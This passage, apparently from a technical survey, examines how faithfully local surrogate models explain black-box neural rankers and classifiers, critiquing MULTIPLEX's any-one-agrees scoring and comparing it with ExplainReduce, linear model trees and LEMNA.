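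The rule for choosing which surrogate to use on each pair is part of the explanation, because an unrestricted rule can reproduce any set of verdicts. Given any order of the items and its reverse, exactly one of the two agrees with the judge on each pair, so someone who picks between them after seeing the verdict will always be right. For ten items, this takes 45 choices, one for each verdict. The two orders contribute nothing, because the list of choices is just a copy of the judge's answers. Scoring fidelity by the any-one-agrees rule, which counts a pair as explained if at least one surrogate orders it correctly, also implicitly picks the surrogate after seeing the verdict.

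The rule should therefore use only the input, and its author should state it before seeing the black-box model's answer. "Length decides when one answer is more than twice as long as the other" meets this standard, and its predictions can turn out wrong. "Length decided this time", said after the judge has picked the shorter answer, makes no prediction. An author can also overfit a rule by adjusting it to known verdicts, so the test should use new pairs.

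A selection rule divides the inputs into regions and so sets what Poyiadzi and colleagues call the coverage of each proxy. A reader who knows the proxies but not the boundaries between their regions can't tell which proxy applies to a new input.

### Readability and shared errors

If the proxies can be chosen freely, a surrogate that combines several can express anything a single proxy can, because it can give one proxy all the weight, repeat it in the vote or always select it. But the reader has more to follow. Three rankers like Singh and Anand's, each with its own word list, could have three formulas and 30 added words in total, plus the weights or the rule that combines them.

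The extra work for the reader depends on how the proxies are combined. With a weighted sum, the reader can break the difference between two items' scores into one contribution per proxy. A majority vote shows which proxies favoured each item but not by how much. If a rule selects one proxy for each case, a single verdict can be explained by that proxy and the condition that selected it. This may be the shortest explanation of the three, but the reader still needs the whole rule to predict the next verdict.

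Several proxies together can reproduce a ranking more faithfully than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a search engine ranks four documents A, B, C, D, and three proxies rank them B, A, C, D; A, C, B, D; and A, B, D, C. Each proxy orders five of the six pairs correctly, and a majority vote orders all six correctly because each proxy gets a different pair wrong. If all three proxies had ranked the documents A, C, B, D, the vote would still put B and C in the wrong order.

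The effect is similar for longer lists. The table assumes three proxies, each with 80% pair agreement. The last column gives the upper limit for selection, which a rule would reach only if it always picked a correct proxy when there was one.

| Where the proxies err | Majority vote | Upper limit for selection |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Independently of one another | 89.6% | 99.2% |
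| Always on different pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Two at a time, never all three | 70% | 100% |

In the last row, the vote does worse than any of the proxies alone because a majority of the proxies share every mistake. A weighted sum with positive weights can't correct a pair that every proxy gets wrong, since the wrong item scores higher on every term. A negative weight might correct it, but the surrogate would then rank items lower for scoring well on that proxy, which is hard to justify to a reader.

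A proxy's own pair agreement is a poor guide to whether it is worth adding. If two of three proxies give the same verdict on every pair, the third never changes the majority vote, however accurate it is.

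## Did combining three simple rankers raise fidelity?

Lyu and Anand tested the idea in 2023 with a method called MULTIPLEX. Like Singh and Anand's method, it adds up to ten words to the query, but it gives the longer query to three simple rankers instead of one. Lyu and Anand report fidelity 37% to 54% higher than that of existing methods. Much of this gain may come from how they count agreement.

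The three rankers score a document d for a query q as follows:

word matching = (1/|d|) · Σₜ tf(t, d)

position-aware = (1/|d|) · Σₜ Σₚ tf(t, p) / p

word embedding = (1/(|q| · |d|)) · Σₜ Σ_w cos(t, w)

Here t runs over the query's words, w over the document's words and p over its paragraph numbers. |q| and |d| are the lengths of the query and the document in words, and tf counts how often a word occurs. The word-matching ranker measures what share of the document consists of query words. The position-aware ranker does the same but divides each occurrence by its paragraph number, because news articles tend to put the important things first. The word-embedding ranker averages the similarity in meaning between every query word and every document word, so "piano" can count towards "keyboard". It uses GloVe embeddings, which represent each word by the same numbers in every context. Lyu and Anand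 consider BERT's embeddings, which change with the context, harder for people to interpret.

Suppose two 100-word articles each contain the query words four times. In article A, three of the occurrences are in the first paragraph and one is in the second. In article B, all four are in the fourth paragraph. The word-matching ranker gives both articles a score of 0.04. The position-aware ranker gives A (3 + 1/2)/100 = 0.035 and B (4/4)/100 = 0.01, so it ranks A first.

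The position-aware formula is worth checking before repeating the experiment. As printed, it sums over the document's words, which must be a mistake because the score would then not depend on the query. Even with that corrected, the score can never exceed the word-matching score. Lyu and Anand describe the position-aware score's range as much larger, so their software may compute it differently.

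The rankers give different words. For the query "bobcat", the word-matching ranker alone gives "charlotte", "north", "sales" and "2008". Charlotte once had a basketball team called the Bobcats. The word-embedding ranker gives "felidae", "carnivorous" and "extinction", which relate to the animal. MULTIPLEX gives mostly animal words but also "north" and "gvwr" (short for a vehicle's maximum loaded weight), presumably because Bobcat is also a brand of machinery.

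### How MULTIPLEX chooses the words

For each ranker, MULTIPLEX builds a matrix of candidate words and document pairs like Singh and Anand's. It then looks for one set of word weights x that works for all three matrices:

minimise −Σₖ tanh(vₖ) + ‖x‖

where v = tanh(xᵀM₁) + tanh(xᵀM₂) + tanh(xᵀM₃)

Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and their total must lie between a and b. The product xᵀM₁ adds up the chosen words' entries in the first matrix to give the word-matching ranker's margin for every pair. The inner tanh limits the influence of any one ranker. The sum vₖ is a combined margin for pair k, which is positive when the three rankers together favour the black-box ranker's order.

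The outer tanh approximately counts the pairs, adding almost 1 for a pair that is clearly right and almost −1 for one that is clearly wrong. An exact count would jump between these values, so a solver that improves the weights in small steps couldn't use it. The sparsity penalty ‖x‖ is the sum of the weights, so a word at full weight adds 1 to the penalty and has to raise the approximate count by more than 1 to be worth including, unless the lower limit a requires more words. The problem isn't convex, so the solver can return a good set of words that isn't the best one.

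### The reported results

Lyu and Anand explained three neural rankers. BERT processes the query and document together. DPR uses separate BERT models to turn the query and document into vectors, then compares the vectors. DRMM counts how many document words fall at each level of similarity to each query word. The test used 40 queries from ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages, and 40 from TREC-DL 2019, where the documents are short passages. For each query, MULTIPLEX used the top 100 documents, 200 candidate words and 500 sampled document pairs, and selected at most ten words.

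The first of three comparison methods gave the same three rankers only the query. The second used words from DeepLIFT, an attribution method that needs access to the black-box ranker's internals, and it couldn't be applied to DRMM, whose input contains no words. The third was Singh and Anand's greedy method with a single word-matching ranker.

The table gives three versions of fidelity, each a share of pairs. "All" covers every pair among the 100 documents. "Clear" leaves out pairs whose black-box scores are less than 2 apart for BERT, or less than 0.05 apart for DPR and DRMM. "Fitted" covers only the 500 pairs used to choose the words.

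| Black-box ranker | Method | ClueWeb09, all | Clear | Fitted | TREC-DL, all | Clear | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Bare query, three rankers | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| BERT | DeepLIFT words | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| BERT | Greedy, one ranker | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| BERT | MULTIPLEX | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
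| DPR | Bare query, three rankers | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DPR | DeepLIFT words | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| DPR | Greedy, one ranker | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DPR | MULTIPLEX | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| DRMM | Bare query, three rankers | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| DRMM | Greedy, one ranker | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
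| DRMM | MULTIPLEX | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

MULTIPLEX has the highest score in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is DPR on ClueWeb09, where the greedy method scores slightly higher on the fitted pairs. On all pairs, MULTIPLEX scores 0.85 to 0.88 and the greedy method scores 0.53 to 0.63. The relative gain, calculated from the rounded figures, is 38% to 60%, close to the range that Lyu and Anand give.

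If these scores were ordinary pair agreement, 0.88 would correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.76. The best single surrogate in *Rank-LIME* reached a tau of 0.47 on a BERT ranker, although on much shorter lists.

### What the scoring rule contributes

Lyu and Anand count a pair of documents as explained if any one of the three rankers orders it the same way as the model being explained. MULTIPLEX, the DeepLIFT words and the bare query therefore each have three chances to match a pair, while the greedy method has one.

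The rule is so generous that three independent coin flips would score about as well as MULTIPLEX. Each flip orders half of all pairs correctly on average, and all three fail on one pair in eight, so together they would score 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Any ordering combined with its exact reverse would score 1, because one of the two is correct on every pair.

Real rankers don't behave like independent coin flips. The three rankers here receive the same words, and two of them count the same occurrences, so they often make the same mistakes. This lowers the score that they would get by chance. To see by how much, let s be the share of pairs on which all three rankers give the same verdict, and let a be the share of those unanimous verdicts that are correct. If there are no ties, at least one ranker is right whenever the three disagree. The score is therefore

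any-one-agrees score = (1 − s) + s · a = 1 − s(1 − a)

Only a depends on the black-box ranker's order. If the simple rankers had nothing to do with that order, a would be about 0.5.

| Average agreement between two of the simple rankers | Unanimous pairs, s | Score by chance | Accuracy on unanimous pairs, a, if the score is 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.875 | 52% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 70% |
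| 70% | 55% | 0.725 | 78% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.65 | 83% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.575 | 86% |

A score of 0.88 could therefore show very little or a good deal, depending on how often the rankers agree with one another, which Lyu and Anand don't report. The DeepLIFT results suggest that they may agree often. For DPR on TREC-DL, the DeepLIFT words scored only 0.60, so no ranker was right on 40% of pairs. If unanimous verdicts were right at least half the time, the rankers must have agreed on at least 80% of pairs, although ties could also have produced such a low score. MULTIPLEX uses different words, and the rankers may agree less often on those.

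Under this formula, added words can also raise the score without making any verdict more reliable. Suppose 65% of unanimous verdicts are correct. If the added words reduce the share of unanimous pairs from 54% to 34%, the score rises from 0.81 to 0.88.

The bare query is a fairer baseline for MULTIPLEX than the greedy method is, because the bare query and MULTIPLEX both get three attempts at each pair. On all pairs, MULTIPLEX leads the bare query by 0.05 to 0.07, or 6% to 9%. Since both use three rankers, this lead measures the gain from adding well-chosen words, not the gain from combining rankers.

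Part of that lead comes from the 500 pairs used to choose the words, which are about a tenth of the 4,950 pairs among 100 documents. For BERT on TREC-DL, MULTIPLEX leads the bare query by 0.34 on these fitted pairs, which accounts for about 0.03 of its 0.05 lead on all pairs. Assuming every query had 100 documents and 500 distinct fitted pairs, the lead on the remaining pairs was about 0.02 for all three rankers on TREC-DL, give or take 0.01 for rounding. On ClueWeb09, it was 0.05 to 0.06.

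Lyu and Anand also compare the bare query with the greedy method, which had extra words. They conclude that having several ranking formulas, particularly one for similarity of meaning, matters more than having extra words. That may be true, but the bare query had three attempts per pair and the greedy method had one, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the formulas from the benefit of the additional attempts.

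Ties may also have lowered the greedy method's scores. For DRMM on TREC-DL, it scored 0.34 on the pairs it was fitted to, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Short passages often contain none of the chosen words, so a word-matching ranker gives many of them the same score. If tied pairs counted as unexplained, they could easily bring the result below 0.5. The word-embedding ranker almost never produces ties, so methods that include it would avoid most of this effect.

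### The case for MULTIPLEX

Lyu and Anand also fitted each of the three rankers separately with their new solver and compared the scores on clear pairs. The word-embedding ranker did best overall, and combining all three raised fidelity further. That further gain has the same problem as the main result, since the combination gets three attempts at each pair instead of one.

Other comparisons in this test are fair. The word-matching ranker had higher fidelity with words from the new solver than with words from the greedy search. Both versions make one prediction per pair with the same kind of formula, so the difference comes from the search. The word-embedding ranker's lead is also a fair result. At least some of MULTIPLEX's advantage over the greedy method therefore comes from a better search and a better formula, both of which a single ranker could use.

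Lyu (2025), in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, a doctoral dissertation, gives fidelity on clear pairs for three example queries.

| Query | Word matching | Position-aware | Word embedding | MULTIPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adobe indian houses | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| espn sports | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| hp mini 2140 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

MULTIPLEX never beats the best single ranker here, despite its extra attempts. This can happen because each ranker was fitted separately with its own list of words, while MULTIPLEX needs one list that suits all three. For "adobe indian houses", the word-embedding ranker selected "pueblo" and "outhouse", but the other two selected "pdf", which relates to the software company. For the laptop "hp mini 2140", the word-embedding ranker did badly because GloVe has no vectors for some of the words.

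A different ranker scores highest on each query, which supports Lyu and Anand's view that no one formula suits every ranking. It also suggests that one ranker chosen for each query could be a simpler explanation than a combination. Choosing the best ranker after seeing the scores would average 0.96 on these queries, compared with 0.94 for MULTIPLEX and 0.86 to 0.90 for any one ranker used throughout. Three examples picked as illustrations can't show which approach is better. A proper comparison would choose each query's ranker using the fitted pairs and test it on other pairs.

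Stronger evidence for MULTIPLEX comes from a test that doesn't use the any-one-agrees rule. Lyu and Anand took a document that was probably irrelevant, such as the lowest-ranked one, added a method's words to it, and measured how many places it rose when the black-box ranker ranked it again. MULTIPLEX's words raised documents the most, both on all test queries and on a hand-picked set of ambiguous ones. So the black-box ranker does respond to these words, at least when they are added to a document where they don't belong.

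But the test evaluates the chosen words, not the three rankers that helped choose them. The greedy method differs from MULTIPLEX in both its search and its ranker, and the test didn't include words chosen with the word-embedding ranker alone. Those words might have raised documents just as much.

The words can also help explain individual decisions. For "keyboard review", BERT preferred a page about a musical keyboard to one about a computer keyboard, and DPR preferred the reverse. In the explanations, words related to music counted in favour of BERT's choice and against DPR's. "Wikipedia" appeared in the explanations for many queries. Lyu and Anand mention this as a possible sign of a spurious correlation, because people who label training data often mark Wikipedia pages as relevant.

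### One prediction per pair

A fair test would combine the three rankers' outputs into one prediction for each pair before checking the black-box ranker's answer. MULTIPLEX already computes such a prediction, because the combined margin v that it uses to choose words is positive for one order and negative for the other. The test would count how often the sign of v matches the black-box ranker's order on pairs not used to choose the words. It would then compare this count with that of the best single ranker, fitted with the same solver, ten-word limit and treatment of ties.

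The published scores only put limits on the result. With MULTIPLEX's words, no majority vote could score above 0.85 to 0.88, because all three rankers are wrong on the remaining pairs. The same limit applies to the sign of v. The lower limit depends on how often the rankers are unanimous. For DPR on TREC-DL, where MULTIPLEX scored 0.87, a vote would score at least the share of unanimous pairs minus 0.13. If the rankers were unanimous on 80% of pairs, the vote would score at least 0.67, which is better than the greedy method's 0.63. If they were unanimous on only 55%, it could score as low as 0.42.

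Lyu's dissertation repeats the 2023 table and the any-one-agrees rule unchanged. In *ir_explain*, Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe a software library that includes MULTIPLEX and can run Singh and Anand's method with any one of its three rankers. Much of the software for a fair test therefore exists. They didn't re-measure MULTIPLEX's fidelity, but they show its words for two queries. For "causes of stroke?", the words were "stroke", "clot", "causes", "vast" and "die".

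Saha and colleagues repeated the experiments of Llordes and colleagues, who searched for a query that makes BM25 return a neural ranker's top ten. With the more thorough search method, the overlap between BM25's results and the neural ranker's was 0.38 to 0.42, down from 0.49 to 0.52 in the original. Saha and colleagues suspect randomness in the method but haven't established the cause. A drop of about a fifth is a reason for caution about any fidelity score that hasn't been reproduced, which seems to include MULTIPLEX's. A brief literature search found no repetition of the MULTIPLEX experiment, either on rerankers built from large language models or on older rankers, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

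Other researchers have used surrogates that do give one combined prediction. Wang's (2024) master's thesis, *Explanations for black-box rankers with Generalized Additive Models*, uses models that compute a separate contribution from each feature and add these into a single score. The most detailed results of this kind come from *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, published two years before MULTIPLEX.

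That study combines retrieval axioms, which are formal rules about what a sensible ranker should do. One rule is that if two documents are equally long, the one that contains the query word more often should rank higher. Others concern how close together the query words are, or whether the document contains words with similar meanings. The study turns 20 such rules into functions that compare two documents and output which should rank higher, or no preference. A random forest of 128 decision trees, fitted separately for each query, combines the 20 outputs into one prediction, and is scored only on document pairs held out from fitting.

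| Collection | Black-box ranker | Type | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (mostly news) | BM25 | Classic | 0.75 |
| Robust04 | TF-IDF | Classic | 0.66 |
| Robust04 | PL2 | Classic | 0.78 |
| Robust04 | MP-COS | Neural | 0.67 |
| Robust04 | DRMM | Neural | 0.68 |
| Robust04 | PACRR-DRMM | Neural | 0.72 |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | BM25 | Classic | 0.64 |
| MS MARCO | TF-IDF | Classic | 0.60 |
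| MS MARCO | PL2 | Classic | 0.63 |
| MS MARCO | BERT-3S | Neural | 0.61 |
| MS MARCO | DAI-MaxP | Neural | 0.59 |

The chance level is 0.5, whereas under the any-one-agrees rule 20 independent coin flips would score 0.999999. A forest fitted to shuffled rankings scored below 0.52. The scores in the table are therefore above chance but modest, especially on MS MARCO, where the forest gets about two pairs in five wrong.

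DRMM appears in both studies. When only the query's own words are used, its score is 0.68 with 20 rules and one prediction per pair, and 0.80 to 0.82 with three rankers and three attempts per pair. The difference can't all be attributed to the scoring rule, because the collections differ and the axiom study covered the top 1,000 documents rather than the top 100. Still, surrogates that make only one prediction per pair score closer to the greedy method's 0.53 to 0.63 than to MULTIPLEX's 0.85 to 0.88.

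The forest did best on pairs with very different black-box scores and was hardly better than chance on close ones. For the query "piracy", it reproduced DRMM's order for 82% of pairs, but the rules agreed poorly with the order of the top ten. Most of the pairs it ordered correctly were of documents far apart in the list.

Many of the rules rarely applied. On Robust04, only about 7% of document pairs were similar enough in length for the word-frequency rules, even though the study allowed a difference of 10%. Three of the rules about closeness applied to 21% of pairs. A rule can't correct another rule's mistake on a pair where it doesn't apply, so the forest had fewer than 20 independent signals to combine.

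The study compares the forest with chance, not with the best single rule, so it doesn't measure how much combining the rules helped. It does show that a combination can work almost perfectly if it includes the right rules. When the forest also received the verdicts of two of the classic rankers, it could reproduce the third with more than 99% agreement. Adding such verdicts raised agreement with the neural rankers only moderately, so the classic rankers' word-count formulas weren't enough to reproduce them.

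Related words may be one of the missing factors. *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* (2024) extends BM25 to BM25T by adding a thesaurus of words that a neural ranker treats as relevant to one another. BM25T gives each document one score, so it predicts only one order for each pair. Fidelity is measured as the correlation between its scores and the neural ranker's over the top 1,000 documents for each query. For a ranker that reads query and document together, the average correlation across a group of test collections was 0.507 with BM25 and 0.630 with BM25T. If both sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, pair agreement would rise from about 67% to 72%.

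BM25T did better on every collection in the group except Quora, a set of questions from a question-and-answer site. Although BM25T is a global surrogate, because it uses the same thesaurus for every query, the result suggests that adding similarity of meaning to word matching can raise fidelity when the surrogate must make a single prediction. The gain was much smaller than the 37% to 54% reported for MULTIPLEX.

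## Does combining surrogates help outside ranking?

Several simple surrogates often match an ordinary classifier more closely than one linear surrogate does. The same is true for regressors, models that predict a number such as a car's resale value. But the published tests usually compare the combination with a much simpler alternative, so it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from using several surrogates or just from the added flexibility. The tests described here date from 2018 to 2025, and none involved a language model.

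### A few surrogates picked from hundreds

ExplainReduce, by Seppäläinen and colleagues, starts with hundreds of local surrogates, each made for a different data point by LIME or a similar method. Surrogates for similar points are often nearly interchangeable, so a handful could replace them all.

To find that handful, ExplainReduce applies every surrogate to every data point and records the errors. This table shows invented errors for three surrogates on six restaurant reviews.

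| Surrogate | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 | Review 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The user sets a tolerance ε, and a set S of surrogates covers a point if at least one of them has an error within it:

C(S, ε) = (number of points j with min over i in S of ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ ε) / n

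With a tolerance of 0.05, A covers four reviews, B covers three and C covers two. Together, A and C cover all six.

One version of ExplainReduce looks for the k surrogates with the highest coverage. Another minimises the average error when each point uses its best surrogate. A third, balanced version weights coverage and the relative reduction in error equally. Seppäläinen and colleagues find that the balanced version performs best overall.

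All three versions use a greedy search. In the example, it picks A and then C, because C adds two reviews and B would add only one. Unlike Singh and Anand's search for query words, this search has the 63% guarantee, partly because points that the set already covers stay covered when a surrogate is added.

In practice, the greedy search does much better than the guarantee. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared it with the exact solution for choosing five of 100 LIME surrogates, which can be done in about 75 million ways. On four datasets, greedy coverage averaged 97% to 99% of the optimum. It was worse at minimising error. On one dataset, its average error was about twice the lowest possible on the points used for fitting, though only 20% above it on unseen points.

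Coverage has the same weakness as the any-one-agrees rule, because it uses the black-box output to pick the best surrogate. ExplainReduce can't do that for a new input, so it finds the most similar data point it has already processed and uses the surrogate that fitted that point best. A new review that most resembled Review 5 would get surrogate C. Seppäläinen and colleagues measured fidelity on unseen data in this way, with one prediction per input. MULTIPLEX still lacks this kind of test.

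The experiments used twelve datasets, ranging from 2,059 used vehicles to 266,421 simulated particle jets. The black-box models included random forests and neural networks. On most datasets, five surrogates came close to the fidelity of the full set of 500 on unseen points, and sometimes beat it. The error fell quickly as the set grew and levelled off after about five surrogates. On a dataset of gas turbine readings, small sets were also about as unstable as the full set. Five surrogates can beat 500, probably because the full set includes some bad ones, such as LIME fits distorted by sampling noise, that the search leaves out.

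Seppäläinen and colleagues also tested the method on data they generated in four clusters, each with its own linear formula. The four surrogates the search kept were close to the four formulas, and the method assigned most test points the surrogate for their own cluster.

The falling error is good evidence that several surrogates can beat one. Every surrogate in the set is equally simple, and each new input gets only one prediction. But a single linear model did better than the set on unseen items in the Adult records.

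The reader also has to understand both the five lists of weights and the rule for choosing among them. That rule depends on distances to hundreds of data points, which nobody can work out by hand. Seppäläinen and colleagues note the related limitation that the search ignores where in the data each surrogate applies.

### A separate line for each part of the neighbourhood

A linear model tree is a decision tree with a linear model at each end point instead of a fixed answer, so readers can see how the surrogate is chosen. Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, fit one around each input they want to explain.

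The method first finds the input's 20 nearest neighbours in the training data. It trains a generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks that learns to produce realistic fake data) on these neighbours and uses it to create 500 similar points, which the black-box model labels. To build the tree, the software tries different thresholds on each feature, fits a linear model on either side, and keeps the split with the smallest error. It then splits the parts again.

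The user sees the conditions that lead to the input's end point and the weights of the linear model there. For one loan application, the conditions were at least four accounts opened in the past 24 months and a credit utilisation of at most 81.4%. Above 81.4%, a different linear model applied, and different features mattered most.

Lahiri and Edakunni compared this surrogate with LIME's linear model and with the decision tree from LORE, a method that explains predictions with rules and handles only classification. They explained 25 test points in each of seven datasets and gave all three surrogates the samples LIME had generated. The R² values in the table are converted from the standardised errors they report.

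| Dataset | Measure | LIME | LORE's decision tree | Linear model tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | Label agreement | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Breast | Label agreement | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BankNote | Label agreement | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pima | Label agreement | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ForestFire | R² | 0.31 | – | 0.69 |
| Abalone | R² | 0.79 | – | 0.89 |
| AutoMpg | R² | 0.66 | – | 0.84 |

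The linear model tree beats LIME everywhere, as expected, because each surrogate was scored on the same points it was fitted to, which favours the most flexible one. In the classification tests, the tree could have up to 16 leaves, each with its own linear model.

Twenty-five points per dataset is also a small sample, and Lahiri and Edakunni report averages without a measure of spread. Every black-box model was a random forest, which is made of decision trees, so surrogates that split the data may have had an advantage.

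LORE's ordinary decision tree did as well as the linear model tree on three of the four classification datasets. In another test, with 50 points from each of three datasets, LORE's label agreement was 0.99 on all three, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the linear model tree and 0.87 or 0.88 for LIME. Each method used its own samples in that test, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that splitting the neighbourhood accounts for most of the gain in classification, and that fitting a separate line in each part adds little.

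The linear model tree's advantage over LIME mostly disappeared when each method was tested on the other's samples. Lahiri and Edakunni fitted the tree to points from their own generator and tested it on LIME's points, then did the reverse for LIME. The tree did worse than LIME on five of the seven datasets. On the Breast dataset, the tree's agreement fell from 0.99 to 0.62, while LIME's fell from 0.93 to 0.91. They attribute the result to noise in LIME's samples, but overfitting or extrapolating beyond the region where the linear models were fitted could also explain it.

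The same limit appears in how often the linear model tree's predictions matched the black-box model's. They matched 95% to 97% of the time on the tree's own synthetic points, but only 76% to 80% of the time on the records that met its conditions, which were roughly half of each dataset. When the black-box model was a shallow decision tree whose features were known, the linear model tree identified those features about as well as LIME on two datasets and worse on a third.

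### A mixture of lines around one input

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, fit several lines to the perturbations of a single input. They designed the method for security software, such as a classifier that detects malicious PDF files and a neural network that finds where each function starts in a program's bytes. Their surrogate is a mixture of K linear regressions:

y = Σₖ πₖ · (βₖ · x + εₖ)

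Here βₖ holds the feature weights of line k, πₖ is that line's share of the mixture, and εₖ is random error with mean zero. The expectation maximisation algorithm starts with a guess at the lines, assigns each perturbation to the lines that predict its output best, refits the lines, and repeats until the results barely change. The fused lasso constraint limits how much the weights can change from one feature to the next, so neighbouring bytes or words get similar weights.

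The mixture can capture groups of perturbations that follow different linear patterns. But the shares πₖ are the same for every input, so they don't determine which pattern applies to a new one, and averaging the patterns only gives another linear surrogate.

The complaint classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of "not" and "bad" is present shows the difficulty. Two constant surrogates, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, fit all four word combinations perfectly if someone chooses between them after seeing the classifier's answer. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.5 for every input, which is as uninformative as LIME's surrogate.

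Guo and colleagues pick the one line in the mixture that best approximates the classifier near the input and show the user only the features with the largest weights in that line. The explanation is therefore as short as LIME's, but it leaves out the other lines, which helped to fit the data.

They used six lines, and both their method and LIME used 500 perturbations. The table shows the root mean squared error in the predicted probability. The function-start detector appears four times because they trained a separate version for each compiler optimisation level.

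| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Function start, level 0 | 0.178 | 0.010 |
| Function start, level 1 | 0.153 | 0.020 |
| Function start, level 2 | 0.153 | 0.011 |
| Function start, level 3 | 0.175 | 0.011 |
| PDF malware | 0.118 | 0.026 |

LEMNA's error is between 4 and 18 times smaller, but it is measured only at the inputs being explained, not in their neighbourhoods, and a line that passes through an input has no error there whatever its slope. Guo and colleagues also don't say how they get one prediction from six lines. If they averaged the lines, the surrogate was linear and something else must explain the smaller error. If they used the best line for each input, they may have chosen it using the model output it was meant to predict.

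The six lines were far more complex than LIME's model. The PDF classifier has 135 features, so six lines have 810 weights, more than the number of perturbations, while LIME had at most 135 weights to fit. For that classifier, Guo and colleagues set the fused lasso's limit so high that it hardly restricted the weights.

Guo and colleagues' deletion test is fairer because each method has to select the same number of features. After they deleted LEMNA's top five features, the function-start detector kept its original answer at most a quarter of the time. Deleting LIME's features had less effect, and on PDF files it had no more effect than deleting random ones. But even this test can't separate the benefits of the mixture and the fused lasso, because they report no results for a single line with the fused lasso. Using four lines instead of six made almost no difference.

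An independent test reached the opposite result. *Don't Paint It Black* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on four security systems by deleting up to 40 of each method's top features and tracking the probability that the system still gave to its original answer. A lower average probability means that the method found features that mattered more to the system's answer.

| System | LIME | LEMNA | Time per explanation, LIME | Time, LEMNA |
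|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, from listed features | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.03 s | 4.6 s |
| PDF malware | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.03 s | 2.6 s |
| Android malware, from raw code | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.7 s | 686 s |
| Vulnerable source code | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.03 s | 6.1 s |

LIME did better than LEMNA on all four systems, including the PDF malware one, and was about 90 to 930 times faster. This wasn't an exact replication, because Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods and used three lines instead of six. The number of lines probably doesn't explain the conflict, since changing it between four and six made little difference. LEMNA's advantage over LIME is in doubt until someone does an exact replication.

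Adding more linear models can't help when so few perturbations change the classifier's decision that the surrogate has almost nothing to learn from. Deleting features from a harmless Android app, for instance, rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues consider an explanation meaningful only if at least 20 of the 500 perturbations change the decision, and on average 29% of inputs fell short of that threshold.

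Later work has used mixtures and groups of surrogates for other purposes. *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a related mixture as a surrogate for a whole model. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez) runs LIME many times on one input and measures how well the feature rankings agree. For a picture of a bird, agreement rose when each surrogate had more perturbations, but not when there were more surrogates. Agreement helps a user decide how far to trust a feature ranking, but it doesn't measure fidelity.

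### What an equal comparison would need

For a black-box model with ten features, LIME needs at most 11 numbers, one weight per feature and a starting value.

| Surrogate | Numbers to fit, at most | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 11 | Nothing |
| Five linear models, as in ExplainReduce | 55 | A stored surrogate for each data point |
| Linear model tree with four levels of splits | 176 | 15 splits |
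| Mixture of six lines, as in LEMNA | 72 | A way to pick the line to show |

A fairer comparison for the five linear models would be one linear model with a product term for every pair of features. It would have 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 parameters, almost the same as the five models' 55. Both surrogates could learn from the same samples and make one prediction for each new point. If the five models still did better, the gain would come from dividing up the inputs and not just from the extra parameters. None of the three studies reports this comparison.

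The right baseline for a linear model tree also depends on how the reader will use the tree. Understanding one decision requires only a single path through the tree and the weights at its end, which is little more than LIME shows. Predicting decisions on new inputs requires the whole tree, which should then be compared with a single surrogate of the same total size.

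## Can a local surrogate explain a single verdict of a language model judge?

A local surrogate can explain a judge's verdict much as it explains a classifier's label, but there is little evidence on how faithful the explanation is. Of the three recent methods described below, MExGen was tested on summaries and question answering, ProtoSurE on text classification, and only CLoVE on judges. Those judges labelled one text at a time, so none of the three methods was tested on a choice between two answers.

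### Two ways of judging

A judge can score a single answer or pick the better of two. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls these pointwise and pairwise judging. Pointwise judges often score an answer on several named qualities. For example, the instructions in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) define a helpfulness scale on which 0 means the answer is no use at all, 2 means it helps partly but misses the overall goal, and 4 means it is extremely helpful.

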